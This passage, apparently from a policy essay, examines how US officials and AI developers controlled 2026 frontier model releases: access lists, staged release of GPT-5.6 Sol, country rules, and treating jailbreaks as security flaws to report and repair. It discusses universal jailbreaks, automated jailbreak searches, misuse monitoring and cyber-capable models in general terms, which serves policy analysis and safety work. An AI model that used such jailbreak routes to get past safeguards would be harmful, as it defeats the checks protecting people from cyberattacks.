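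Some details came out after officials met more than ten AI companies on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the framework covers only closed models. Trump's advisers told the companies that they would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for the time being. This is a large gap, since developers cannot undo the release of weights. The US government also has little power to make a Chinese developer take part.

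Critics disagree about whether the scheme is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The June order supports Ji's view, at least for American developers of the strongest models. The scheme is probably compulsory for them in practice, but it lacks the published rules that a compulsory scheme would normally have.

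### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies in three sizes, of which Sol was the most capable. The release is an example of how a developer could cooperate with the government. The Next Web (2026) calls it the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

The accounts differ on how much control the government had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies' participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company started with a small group at the government's request and had told the government about the partners' participation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. The request came so soon after the order against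 Anthropic that it must have been hard to refuse.

Federal agencies evaluated the models during the preview. On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI started the general release with the administration's approval, according to Quartz (2026).

Caution about Sol was reasonable. OpenAI found it competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in the Chrome browser. Sol also found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in Firefox and Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome), but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

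For those 13 days, OpenAI's restriction excluded more people than the June order formally did, since it also kept out almost all Americans. But it didn't take away a model anyone was already using. Companies without Sol could keep using GPT-5.5, whereas Fable 5's users lost access in the middle of their work. A staged release also doesn't require the developer to find out anyone's nationality.

A preview of this size is useful for testing premise 1 and for showing how often the safeguards block legitimate work, but much less useful for testing premise 2. Twenty trusted companies have little reason to spend weeks attacking a model they were lucky to get, and many researchers who would like to attack it have to wait for the general release. OpenAI partly made up for this by having outside experts test the safeguards.

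OpenAI itself wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners".

### Who gets onto the lists

Vetted access and staged release both depend on a list of approved users. The early lists favoured large American organisations, such as Glasswing's launch partners and the US institutions that Lutnick exempted on 26 June.

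A place on a list is also worth money. JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its software long before most small banks could, and an early user of GPT-5.6 could build products that its competitors could not yet match. This raises the worry that the government could favor some companies over others, as in the headline of a trade-press article on the executive order, *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

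Officials chose companies without published criteria, and Lutnick could change his list at any time. Spencer Fane objects that Lutnick's letter of 30 June gives no criteria for reimposing the controls, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A company left off a list cannot tell whether it failed a security check, lacked political connections or had not been considered.

A developer that can supervise only a few dozen partners should probably start with large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, because a flaw in their software affects hundreds of millions of people. Small organisations benefit when they receive the repairs. Trump's order also tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

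This reply applies less well to foreign organisations. The rural hospitals and community banks in the order are American, and no US agency has a similar duty towards a hospital in Portugal. Glasswing's expansion to more than 15 countries helped, but it also showed how exposed foreign partners are to the US government changing its mind.

Officials can also defend keeping the test questions secret. If the questions were public, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government fears most. These risks do not justify hiding who may apply for access, how long a decision takes or how to challenge a refusal. Google has proposed an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify safety audits. Such a body could also publish criteria for access, though companies that pay for it would have an interest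 in keeping newcomers out.

If developers decided who gets access, the decisions would still be discretionary. Reddie points out that companies would then control access to strategically important technology, and that their commercial incentives may not match the public interest.

### Rules by country

A government can also sort customers by country instead of by each user's nationality. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups for access to advanced chips and the weights of the strongest closed models. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could trade fairly freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, faced a near-total ban. All other countries could buy only a limited amount of computing power.

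The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the allied group. Reddie notes that it exempted open-weight models. It also did not restrict the use of a model over the internet, so it would not have applied to an ordinary user of Fable 5.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The concern about relations had merit, because the second group contained India, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland.

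A simpler country rule for hosted models could bar only customers who are in, or owned from, a few hostile countries. This fits premise 4 better than a ban on all foreigners, because it targets the states whose hackers appear most often in the threat reports.

Suppose those countries would get 5% of a model's benefit and account for 40% of the harm. If 60% of their attackers evade the rule and all attackers do equal damage, the rule stops 16% of the harm and loses at most 5% of the benefit. It therefore removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, and could be the best choice for some models. The rule against all foreigners in the earlier example failed this test because, with the same rate of evasion, it stopped 32% of the harm but lost up to half the benefit.

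A government rule would improve only modestly on current practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse customers in China and Russia. It would mainly add legal penalties to the companies' account bans, and it would still not cover attackers in friendly countries.

### Repair before recall

The last alternative is to treat a jailbreak the way software companies treat a security flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak reports it privately to the developer, who reproduces it, judges how serious it is, repairs the safeguard and checks the repair. The developer withdraws the model only if the jailbreak is very serious.

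Both leading companies now work roughly like this. Anthropic opened a channel for reports on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws, and began setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, which should make officials less likely to learn of one by chance. OpenAI reproduces and fixes newly discovered jailbreaks, then adds them to its regular tests to detect similar weaknesses if they return.

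Repair is a direct answer to premise 2. The case for doing it without a shutdown depends on a simple comparison. Let h be the harm that an open jailbreak is expected to cause each day, and c the daily cost of taking the model offline. If the repair takes n days either way, leaving the model on costs nh and withdrawing it costs nc. Withdrawal is better only if

h > c

The length of the repair drops out. A slow repair makes both choices worse, but it does not by itself justify a shutdown.

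In June, h was probably very small, because Anthropic found that much weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results. The company had a new classifier for the technique in less than three weeks and could have trained it while Fable 5 stayed online. On 12 June, officials did not know how small h was, so a pause of a few days might have been defensible, but the case for extending it was much weaker.

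Instead of leaving a model alone or withdrawing it, a developer can block a whole subject until the flaw is fixed. Anthropic did this with biology when it launched Fable 5. It could do the same after a serious cyber jailbreak by sending every security question to an older model. Amazon's prompt would have been hard to block this way, because a block wide enough to stop "fix this code" would also have affected a lot of ordinary programming.

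Private reporting fails when the finder is an attacker. A spy who discovers a universal jailbreak will keep quiet, so the developer has to detect the misuse through monitoring. The developer also has an incentive to rate every finding as minor, as officials thought Anthropic had done. A government tester with access to the model could check the rating within days.

Anthropic's own threshold for an emergency also looks high. It promised to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, but its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. By then much of the damage would be done. A better trigger would be a confirmed universal jailbreak that greatly increased attackers' capabilities, even if no one had used it yet.

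### How later models reached foreign users

By November, the leading companies were again selling their new models abroad without an initial government list.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | First users | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 companies | 9 July |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | All eligible users | Same day |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Authorised organisations | None |
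| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | ChatGPT subscribers and developers | Same day |

*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) cover the November launches. Neither describes a nationality test, so a customer in Toronto or Berlin apparently got Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same terms as one in Chicago. The companies' regional bans still applied.

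GPT-6.2 Astra is far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI held back in June. OpenAI placed Sol below its "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities and Astra above it. AISI then ran 12 tests on its most demanding simulated network. Astra completed all 12 and Sol completed none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards to make up for this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the company warned these safeguards might hinder some legitimate security research. OpenAI had also held a model back from everyone, cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards.

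The two launches are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on dangerous abilities. Officials may have gained confidence in the safeguards, or they may have reviewed GPT-6.2 privately under the August framework. Better open-weight models may also have made them less worried about what a jailbreak would add, although Kimi K3.1 Pro did not take over the hardest network in AISI's December comparison. Outsiders can only guess at the reason while the framework stays secret. The wide release does show that the government was willing to let foreigners use a safeguarded model much more capable than Fable 5.

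The versions with weaker safeguards remain harder to get. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers through a similar programme for the life sciences. The page lists no nationality requirement for either. A German security team can therefore buy Fable 5.2 as easily as an American one, but it needs Anthropic to approve its application before it can do much of the work that the safeguards block.
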